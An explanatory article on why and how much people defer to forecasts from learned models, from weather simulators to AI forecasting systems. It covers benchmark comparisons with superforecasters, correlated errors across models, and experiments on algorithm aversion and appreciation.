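# Deference to the Forecasts of Learned Models: Why People Treat Predictions as Authoritative, What It Costs, and What Reduces Over-Trust

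## What are learned simulators, and what counts as deferring to one?

A learned simulator is a computer model that takes a starting situation and generates or scores what would happen next, using patterns learned from past data. Weather services run such models every day, and other people use them to estimate the odds in an election, a patient's recovery, or the public's answers to a survey. Many of these forecasts determine decisions. Deference means letting a forecast replace or outweigh one's own judgement, in a belief or in a decision. It is often sensible, because overruling an accurate storm forecast on a hunch is as much a mistake as trusting a bad forecast and sailing.

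### Written equations and learned rules

For decades, forecasters have predicted the weather by solving equations physicists wrote to describe how air moves, warms and carries moisture. A computer starts from the current state of the atmosphere and steps these equations forward in time. Modellers add approximate formulas for processes such as turbulence and convection. ICON, the established global model of the German weather service (Deutscher Wetterdienst), works this way.

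Since 2 March 2026 the same service has also had a learned model, AICON, in full operation (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, *AICON*, 2026). AICON takes in the state of the atmosphere now and three hours ago, with 93 values for each of about 2.9 million grid points at each time, and puts out the state three hours from now. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds AICON its own output and repeats the step, so a five-day forecast takes 40 steps. The rule that leads from input to output came from training and was not written by anyone. In training, an optimisation procedure adjusted the model's parameters to bring its three-hour forecasts closer to a reconstruction of past weather.

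The difference matters when someone asks why the forecast came out as it did. A specialist can examine what a particular equation or approximation contributed to ICON's forecast, whereas AICON has a large set of fitted numbers in their place. About three quarters of these numbers are free values attached to grid points and to the links between them, which Göcke and colleagues liken to constant geographical information that the model has learned. Most people who check the weather could not trace ICON's forecast either, but somebody at the weather service could make a fair attempt.

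Models that learn from past data also do not necessarily obey physics. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) describes long-range forecasts that are numerically accurate yet too smooth to be realistic. The German team similarly saw fine detail fade from AICON's forecasts when they trained it on eight steps in a row, covering 24 hours, and they gave the method up. The likely reason is that training penalises average error, which a model can reduce by blurring whatever it cannot predict. A smooth area on the map may therefore mean quiet weather, or that the model has averaged over several possible storms.

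However, the two models are not independent, because AICON was trained on a weather reconstruction made by combining a version of ICON with observations. A forecaster therefore learns less when they agree than when two unrelated sources agree.

Learned simulators can also model non-physical systems. A language model is a learned simulator when it is asked for a probability, as when a user describes a situation, asks how likely a central bank is to raise interest rates by June, and gets back "70%". A simulated survey population is another example, in which a language model answers a questionnaire many times, each time as a different respondent. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) treats such synthetic participants as a tool for behavioural and social research.

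### Language models as simulators

The idea that language models are simulators comes largely from *Simulators* (Janus, 2022), an essay about the GPT family of models by a pseudonymous writer on AI safety. These models train on a single task, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Repeatedly drawing a token from the predicted odds and adding it to the text carries the text forward, much as AICON carries the weather forward. *Simulators* compares the model to the laws of physics and distinguishes it from the characters and events in its text, which the essay calls simulacra. The same model can simulate a wise character or a foolish one, and training rewards realistic continuations, whether or not they are true. The essay quotes a user who got a correct answer only after telling the model to simulate a "supersmart version of itself". Scott Alexander explained on his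 blog Astral Codex Ten that, the first time, the model had been completing a text about the question rather than answering it.

The word "simulator" describes the loop that produces the text and does not imply that the network contains a working replica of the world. The essay predates ChatGPT, and developers now give their models a good deal of further training. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, this later training mostly refines one of the many characters the model can simulate, the helpful Assistant. They are unsure how complete that account is. If it is roughly right, the "70%" in the interest-rate example is the figure a helpful assistant would plausibly give, and we can only learn how good it is by comparing it with real outcomes.

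### Trust, reliance and delegation

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, which they can observe. People often say they "trusted" a forecast when they mean that they acted on it, but a person can do one without the other. A ship's captain may have to use a forecast despite having little faith in it, because nothing else is available, or may rate a forecast highly and still sail on instinct.

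Deference is narrower than reliance. A person defers to a forecast only if, without it, they would have believed or done something different, or at least would have had to work out an answer themselves. Someone who already expects rain, sees that the model also predicts rain, and takes an umbrella has relied on the forecast in a loose sense but has not deferred to it.

Taking advice also differs from delegating, which means handing over the decision itself. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis cover, the person hears the advice and makes the final decision. A flood officer who reads that a river has a 70% chance of bursting its banks, and then decides whether to close the road, is taking advice. If the council adopts a rule that the road closes whenever the forecast passes 60%, it has delegated. The distinction is less clear in real workplaces, because an officer who signs every recommendation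 without reading it keeps the decision only formally.

### Measuring the pull of a forecast

Most laboratory work on advice uses a design called the judge-advisor system. It has three steps: the participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and then gives a final estimate. In one experiment by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again, with accurate final answers earning a place in a raffle for a $10 bonus. The researchers then calculated each participant's weight on advice:

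weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone's first estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and their final estimate is 55. They moved 15 of the 20 points toward the advice, so the weight on advice is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. A weight above 0.5 means the advice outweighed the person's own view, which counts as deference here. A few participants move away from the advice or overshoot it, and Logg and colleagues followed the usual practice of resetting those values to 0 or 1. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined.

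Researchers also use this design to study current AI systems. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play a city manager who forecasts municipal tasks, with advice presented as coming from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. When both AI sources were on screen, participants gave their own first judgement roughly a third of the weight. In other rounds, they had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's advice, and some didn't try while others tried without success. Weight on advice measures only how people use advice they have received, so it leaves these participants out.

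A bigger limitation is that this number alone can't show whether someone relied on the advice too much. The person who moved from 40 to 55 has a weight of 0.75 whatever the true value was, but if it was 60 they should have moved further, and if it was 42 the advice increased their error from 2 to 13. In the photograph experiment the true weight was 164 pounds, one pound from the advice, so almost everyone who held back lost accuracy. If the experimenters had supplied a poor estimate, holding back would have been the right response.

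If the advice comes from one randomly chosen person who is about as accurate as oneself, the best general policy is to average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri's model gives the weight for advisers who are better or worse than oneself. Let r be the variance of one's own errors divided by the variance of the adviser's errors (variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a larger value means less precision). With one adviser, the weight on advice is r ÷ (1 + r). Equal precision gives r = 1 and a weight of 0.5. An adviser whose error variance is a third of one's own gives r = 3 and a weight of 0.75, as in the example above. People do not know r, so they have to act on their belief about it. On this account, someone defers too much when they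 believe the forecast is more precise, relative to their own estimate, than it is.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

Many decisions offer no scale to move along. A radiologist accepts or rejects a model's diagnosis, and the diagnosis is right or wrong. That leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Model's output is right | Model's output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
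| **Person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Simple counts of how often people agree with a model cannot fill in this table, because they leave out whether the model was right. Even the table doesn't show whether the model influenced the person. If the radiologist and the model independently make the same mistake, a conventional count records over-reliance. Some researchers therefore look only at cases where either the person's first answer or the model's was correct, but not both. They measure how often people who started out wrong switched to the model's correct answer, and how often people who started out right kept their answer when the model was wrong. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 took this approach. It requires a record of the person's first answer, but people at work often see the model's output before they have formed a view.

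Appropriate reliance is also a hard standard to meet. Imagine a model that is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a user who would get 60 right alone. If the user always follows the model, they get 80 right but over-rely on it in all 20 of its errors. To beat 80, they would need some way to tell the model's wrong answers from its right ones. Without one, always following the model is their best policy, even though it scores badly on a measure of over-reliance.

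One common explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including evidence that contradicts it. Researchers developed the concept while studying aircraft cockpits, and it covers two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, as when a forecaster issues a storm warning that the model supports but the radar does not. In an error of omission, the system fails to flag a problem and the person, who has stopped looking, misses it too. Over-reliance can also occur without automation bias, as when a user follows a wrong forecast because they have no other evidence to consult.

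### When the forecast is a probability

The table above assumes that each output is either right or wrong, which a probability rarely is. If a model gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, so judging the model takes many forecasts. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events occur, so that it rains on about 80 of every 100 days to which it gave an 80% chance of rain.

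Learned weather models can calculate such probabilities by counting how many of their simulated futures include an event. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that starts from the last two states of the atmosphere and produces many possible futures, 56 in its main tests. If 14 of the 56 include a gale at a certain port, the forecast probability of a gale there is 25%.

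A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a place where it rains on half of all days, a model that always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from those that don't. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The model that always gives 50% scores 0.25. An equally well-calibrated model that gives 90% on half the days and 10% on the other half scores 0.09.

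The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.16 on average, while a forecast of 1.0 scores 0.20. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Alet and colleagues trained their model directly on a related score for continuous quantities. For temperature, this score compares the forecast probability of staying at or below each possible threshold with what happened, and adds up the squared errors.

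Next-token prediction also uses a proper scoring rule, as Janus points out, but the outcomes it scores are pieces of text. A language model could match very closely how people write about an election and still be badly wrong about who will win. To find out how accurate its forecasts are, someone has to collect its probabilities for many real events, wait for the results, and score the probabilities against them.

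## How much weight have model forecasts earned?

By late 2026 the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about world events, such as elections, wars and interest rates. Most of the evidence comes from two organisations. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with superforecasters, Tetlock's name for a small group of unusually accurate forecasters in his research. Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts, runs tournaments for people and for AI programs, which it calls bots, and compares the bots with ten professional forecasters, its Pros.

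The leading AI systems do much more than answer a single prompt. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, describes the top system, built by Cassi AI. The system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another language model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

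### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from published records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. Market questions come from public forecasting sites, including Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket, and more often concern one-off events. The Institute adjusts each forecaster's Brier score for the difficulty of the questions and converts it into an index:

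index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning just over 61. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome of every question a probability of 68.9% would also score 68.9. This score is far better than guessing, but it leaves much uncertainty.

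The superforecasters and the newest AI systems answered different questions, because the superforecasters gave their forecasts in July 2024 and the AI systems answer current questions. Without an adjustment, whichever group had the easier questions would look more accurate. For market questions, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore subtracts the squared error of the market's price on the day forecasts were due from the squared error of the forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent reanalysis, works through the figures. On the 57 market questions from 2024 with known outcomes, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100, a difference of −0.017, where lower is better. Cassi's system had a difference of −0.022 on later questions, which ranks it above the superforecasters. According to the Institute, it is the first AI to do so on market questions.

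Across both kinds of question, Cassi's system was still slightly behind the superforecasters in July. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would appear by luck about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14–16%, which is also consistent with chance, but less so. These results can't prove that people and AI are equally accurate, because a small real difference could easily go undetected. They do suggest that progress has been a little faster than the Forecasting Research Institute expected. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected parity for November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

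### Objections to the ForecastBench result

Eight days after the July report, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published a rebuttal titled *Not So Fast*. It objects that the Forecasting Research Institute compared steadily improving AI with a single snapshot of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters in that snapshot also worked largely alone and hardly revised their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which have outperformed individuals in controlled trials. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, and its own evidence that language models fall short comes from what it calls a small sample of client work. But its objection to the old snapshot is sound. The Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation "grows less reliable over time", and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

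The comparison may also be unfair to AI. The superforecasters' score is based on the median of their forecasts, and a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* therefore suggested comparing one model with one person, or a crowd with a crowd. The lack of teamwork biases the comparison in the opposite direction, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

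Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due, and one model, GPT-4.5, produced forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus tested how much forecasters add to the market, using 423,396 forecasts on market questions with known outcomes. Of 527 forecasters, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was clearly more accurate after allowing for the few that would look better by luck among so many. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have counted as clearly more accurate if it had been the only forecaster tested.

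Dominus describes this as losing to the price the forecasters were shown. That slightly overstates their failure, since the scoring uses the price on the due date, which is newer and more accurate. Repeating the older price would score about 70.9 on the index for market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. About a quarter of leaderboard entries score higher than 70.9. The superforecasters saw the price too, and some mentioned it in their explanations, so copying the price can't explain why AI has caught up with them.

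Seeing the market price affects how much someone who has already looked at the market can learn from a typical model. The Institute runs its own basic models twice, with and without the price. According to Dominus, they score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than always answering 50% would earn. No equivalent test exists for the outside companies' systems. The Institute had already disclosed that seeing the price gives models an advantage, and Dominus mainly objects to how other people quote the scores.

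Market prices are also a demanding standard because they pool the views of many people, often with money at stake. The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on US interest-rate decisions and found that the system did about as well. The system's explanations cited market trackers as a main source. Most decisions at work have no market price to consult, so it would be more useful to know how well AI forecasts without one.

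### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving its Pros and the bots the same questions each season. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten Pros answered 99 of the bots' questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It then formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that no bot could join because of luck on the 99. It combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

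The table combines the scores from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
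| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring score has a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been well behind or somewhat ahead. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus in July as evidence that the Pros were winning "by a large margin", which was true of the seasons up to mid-2025. These tournaments are better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench is, because they use current human forecasts and the same questions for both sides.

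However, the near-tie is between teams. Nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot in the spring, and Wilson reports that four did so in the summer. A person who consults a single bot gets a less accurate forecast than the bot team's, and a person who asks an ordinary chatbot probably gets a less accurate one still. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding, the program around a model that searches for evidence and combines forecasts, is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

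Metaculus also runs an open seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots forecast the answers to about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people took first and second place, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. A bot won it, the first time one had won the contest, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

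One win among so many entrants involves a lot of luck. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests, even though he works with Preseen and might be expected to promote them. He is a superforecaster, and a year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind largely because an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, for example, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files.

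### Combining a person's forecast with a model's

A model that is as accurate as a person should not necessarily replace that person, because the two may make different mistakes. Suppose a nurse and a model each forecast how many patients will come to a clinic tomorrow. Neither tends to guess too high or too low on average. The nurse's typical error is h patients and the model's is m (strictly, the square root of the average squared error). The correlation between their errors, r, measures how far they miss in the same direction on the same days. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. (In the previous section r stood for a ratio of variances.)

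If the combined forecast gives weight w to the model and 1 − w to the nurse, its average squared error is

w²m² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·h·m

The first two terms come from each forecaster's own errors, and the third from the errors they share. To find the weight with the smallest average squared error, differentiate with respect to w, set the result to zero and solve:

w = (h² − r·h·m) ÷ (h² + m² − 2r·h·m)

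With h = 10 and m = 8, the model is moderately better than the nurse. The best weight then depends heavily on r:

| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight on the model (w) | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 8.0 |

At r = 0.3, the numerator h² − r·h·m is 100 − 24 = 76 and the denominator is 164 − 48 = 116, so the model's forecast gets a weight of 0.66. The nurse is less accurate than the model, but including her forecast still reduces the typical error from 8 to 7.1. For instance, she may know that a local school has closed, while the model may capture a seasonal pattern that she has missed.

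At r = 0.8 both parts of the fraction are 36, so the best weight is 1 and the nurse should adopt the model's number. Her errors are then the model's errors plus unrelated noise, as would happen if she worked from the same appointment records as the model but read them less carefully. Full deference is right only when the person adds no independent information, which in general happens when r = m ÷ h. If r is higher, the formula gives a weight above 1, which means moving past the model's number, away from the nurse's, though few people know r precisely enough to try that.

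When the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 for any correlation r below 1, as in the previous section. A superforecaster who accepts the near-tie with AI should therefore average the two forecasts. Averaging cuts the typical error by about 19% if r is 0.3, but by less than 3% if r is 0.9, so in that case either forecast alone is almost as good as the average.

Most people are less accurate than superforecasters. Ordinary people score 62.8 on the ForecastBench index, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.37, while the best AI scores 68.8, which corresponds to about 0.31. Taking those figures at face value, an ordinary forecaster should defer completely to the best AI once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.84. That is plausible for questions about public events, where people and models draw on much the same news and unexpected events throw off both sets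 of forecasts. People have more reason not to defer completely if they know something the news doesn't cover, or if they are using an untuned language model, which scores slightly below ordinary people on the same index.

The formula also assumes that neither forecast is consistently too high or too low. If a model regularly overestimates how often events happen, its users should correct its forecast before combining it with their own.

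### Why a second model adds less than it seems to

Someone who doubts a model's forecast may ask another model and feel reassured if the two agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes were already known, along with some background, and gave a probability without searching for news. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes".

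The models might have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged the questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence, 27% of the 568. Removing them left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.78.

If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has correlation r, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent forecasters would:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

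At r = 0.77, two models count as 2 ÷ 1.77, or 1.13, independent forecasters. Three count as 1.18 (Spiro's figure of about 1.3 is too high), and averaging them reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% for three independent forecasters. A hundred models count as 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.77), or about 1.3, and adding more would never raise the figure above 1 ÷ 0.77, which is also about 1.3.

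Spiro contrasts the models' error correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1–0.3 that earlier research found among members of human crowds. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people would count as nearly five independent forecasters. But the contrast probably overstates the difference. Spiro calculated each error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). If three models give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three have an error of −0.7, even if 30% was exactly right. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the unpredictability of events and would remain even if every model gave the right probability. The correlation among people answering the same 568 questions would be a fairer comparison.

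The models in the study are also old, and current systems gather their own evidence. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, so combining a few good systems seems to help somewhat. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Correlated errors cannot explain that drop, since they only limit the benefit of adding forecasters. More likely, the weaker bots pulled the team's forecast away from those of the better bots.

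If many people consult similar models, human crowds could also start to make the same mistakes. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards what eventually happened. Once Spiro controlled for the outcome, the remaining movement towards the models' forecasts was not statistically significant.

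This is weak evidence that nothing spread. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also used the first update following 1 February 2023 as the "after" forecast, when ChatGPT was about two months old, and compared it with models from later years. We can't learn much from it about forecasters who have now had years to get used to AI.

Spiro found that, before ChatGPT, the crowd already overestimated the likelihood of events most in some of the same subjects as the models did, notably technology. With only five subject areas, that pattern could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the models had learned common human misjudgements from their training text. This is another reason to be careful about agreement between people and models, because a person who shares a misjudgement with a model may take the model's agreement as independent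 confirmation.

### Where a good record does not carry over

ForecastBench and Metaculus mostly use precisely worded questions that resolve within weeks or months. A good score on them is little evidence that a model can accurately predict hurricane tracks or simulate survey respondents, which need separate tests. Even among questions about world events, some kinds have been tested much better than others.

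Long-range forecasts are the simplest case because nobody can score them for years. For Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. An AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch took five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they could all be relying on the same mistaken assumption.

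Unprecedented events are also difficult because forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, which gives them little to work with when nothing similar has. For example, Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One example he cites is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, before the end of the year.

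Questions about the effects of an action are harder still to check. Suppose a model says that a recession is likely if the central bank cuts interest rates. It may be right because central banks tend to cut rates when the economy is already weakening. An official deciding whether to cut rates needs to know how much the cut itself would change the chance of a recession. The bank will either cut rates or not, so nobody can observe both outcomes and score the answer directly. Even on ordinary "if" questions, which researchers can score when the condition comes true, the Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse than on standard forecasts. It is now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, according to Alexander. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

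Alexander himself refused to defer on a question with all three difficulties. In July 2026 he asked the same two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres to enforce it. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that had recently put its money and energy into such a treaty. He set the forecasts aside, arguing in Astral Codex Ten that the question was probably outside the range AI forecasters are good at, and that AI experts had previously predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. He admitted it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasts the first time they really challenged his worldview.

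His first reason has some force, since no treaty of this kind exists to learn from. The second is weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts in a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, including AI, were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so AI experts may still be more accurate in their own field. But a treaty depends on what two governments will agree to, so predicting one is more like predicting ordinary geopolitics than predicting the next technical advance.

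Doubts about a forecaster's record are a reason to give its forecasts less weight. Ignoring the forecasts entirely makes sense only if they add nothing to what one already knows, just as full deference makes sense only if what one knows adds nothing to the forecasts. If Alexander had given the treaty a 20% chance, for example, the two forecasts should probably have led him to lower his estimate somewhat, although two forecasts that agree are little more evidence here than one would be.

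Even if he had accepted the 1% forecast, whether his movement should stop campaigning would still have depended on how much the campaign would raise the chance of a treaty and how much good the treaty would do. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% could be worth a great deal of money, and neither forecaster had estimated the campaign's effect on the chance.

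## Do people lean towards model forecasts or away from them?

People lean both ways. Whether someone follows a model's forecast depends heavily on whether they have seen the model make mistakes and on whose judgement they would otherwise use. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human forecast to a more accurate one from an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation when people give the same advice more weight if it is labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person.

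Both terms come from experiments that predate AI chatbots and used much simpler algorithms, but researchers who study AI advice still start from them.

### Watching a model make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people act as university admissions officers. Participants used application details, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how well past MBA students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details.

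The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the right answers. A third did both, and a fourth had no practice round. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer.

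The model's forecasts earned more on average than participants' own ($1.78 against $1.38). Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Across five studies of this kind, 741 people saw forecasts from both the model and a human. For 83% of them, the model was more accurate, but this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

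The pattern also appeared, but more weakly, in a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, even though people's errors there were almost twice as large as the model's. In the larger of two airline studies, with 1,036 participants, some people thought the model more likely than themselves to get a rank exactly right. Of these, 63% bet on the model if they had not watched it and 55% if they had.

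Every group in that study rated the model more likely than a person to be exactly right. This counts against an older explanation of algorithm aversion, which is that people hope for a perfect forecast and think a human is more likely to produce one.

Dietvorst and colleagues argue instead that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the admissions study, participants with no practice round rated their confidence in the model at about 3.0 out of 5, and those who had only watched the model make forecasts rated it at 2.5. Practice lowered confidence in their own forecasts only from 2.7 to 2.5, a drop that could be due to chance. The loss of confidence in the model statistically accounted for part of the shift in choices. But participants gave these ratings after they had chosen, so some may have marked the model down to justify betting on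 themselves.

Some loss of confidence was also reasonable. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it actually got about 6. Seeing the model's forecasts brought their expectations closer to the truth, but people then overestimated its average error. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own guessed that the model missed by 6.5 places on average and that they missed by 8.3. They were about right about themselves, but the model's true average was about 4.4. They still thought the model was more accurate than they were, so a low opinion of its accuracy can't fully explain why so many bet on themselves.

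One possible reason people judge a model's mistakes more harshly is that they expect a person to learn from a mistake and a formula to repeat it. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but the researchers did not test whether changing this belief would change their choice.

### Giving an algorithm's advice more weight

Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency in people who had no record to judge by. They ran two more experiments with the same design as the photograph experiment described earlier. In each, everyone received the same advice, the average of earlier participants' answers. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from people, so the gap in the table measures only the effect of the label.

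| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how a stranger would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The algorithm label helped even for dating, which most people would not think of as a job for an algorithm. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision making, to predict the result. On average, the researchers expected the human label to have the larger effect, by 0.14, but the algorithm label did, by 0.11.

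People can show algorithm appreciation, giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, without over-relying on it. In a further experiment with 671 people, some received advice from one randomly chosen person and others from an algorithm that combined the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. As noted earlier, one other person's estimate should get about 0.5, but an average of 314 people should get nearly all the weight. Participants therefore underweighted the algorithm's advice by more than the person's.

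People's preference for the model's forecast shrinks when the alternative is their own judgement. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people, who saw no track record and had to bet on one source. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% bet on the model, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. Both groups had almost the same confidence in the model, but people trusted their own forecasts more than a stranger's. Part of the apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own opinion.

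Similarly, in the admissions task, participants became more confident in themselves and chose the model less often when Dietvorst and colleagues paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles, a much easier target. Their confidence in the model did not change. In another of the team's studies, 354 people chose between the model and a different participant, and watching the model still made people less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own opinion cannot fully explain the effect.

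The final experiment by Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups repeated the photograph task and gave probabilities for three events, such as whether Britain would formally start leaving the EU before July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. Among people who received "algorithm" advice, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the online participants.

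This is weak evidence that experts in general should listen more to advice. The accuracy comparison covers only three events, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016. One did so days before the deadline, so anyone who ignored the advice probably made a more accurate forecast.

### How the two results fit together

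The experiments agree more than their titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen any forecasts either preferred the model or had no clear preference. People became averse to the model after seeing it make mistakes, and participants in the 2019 experiments never saw any.

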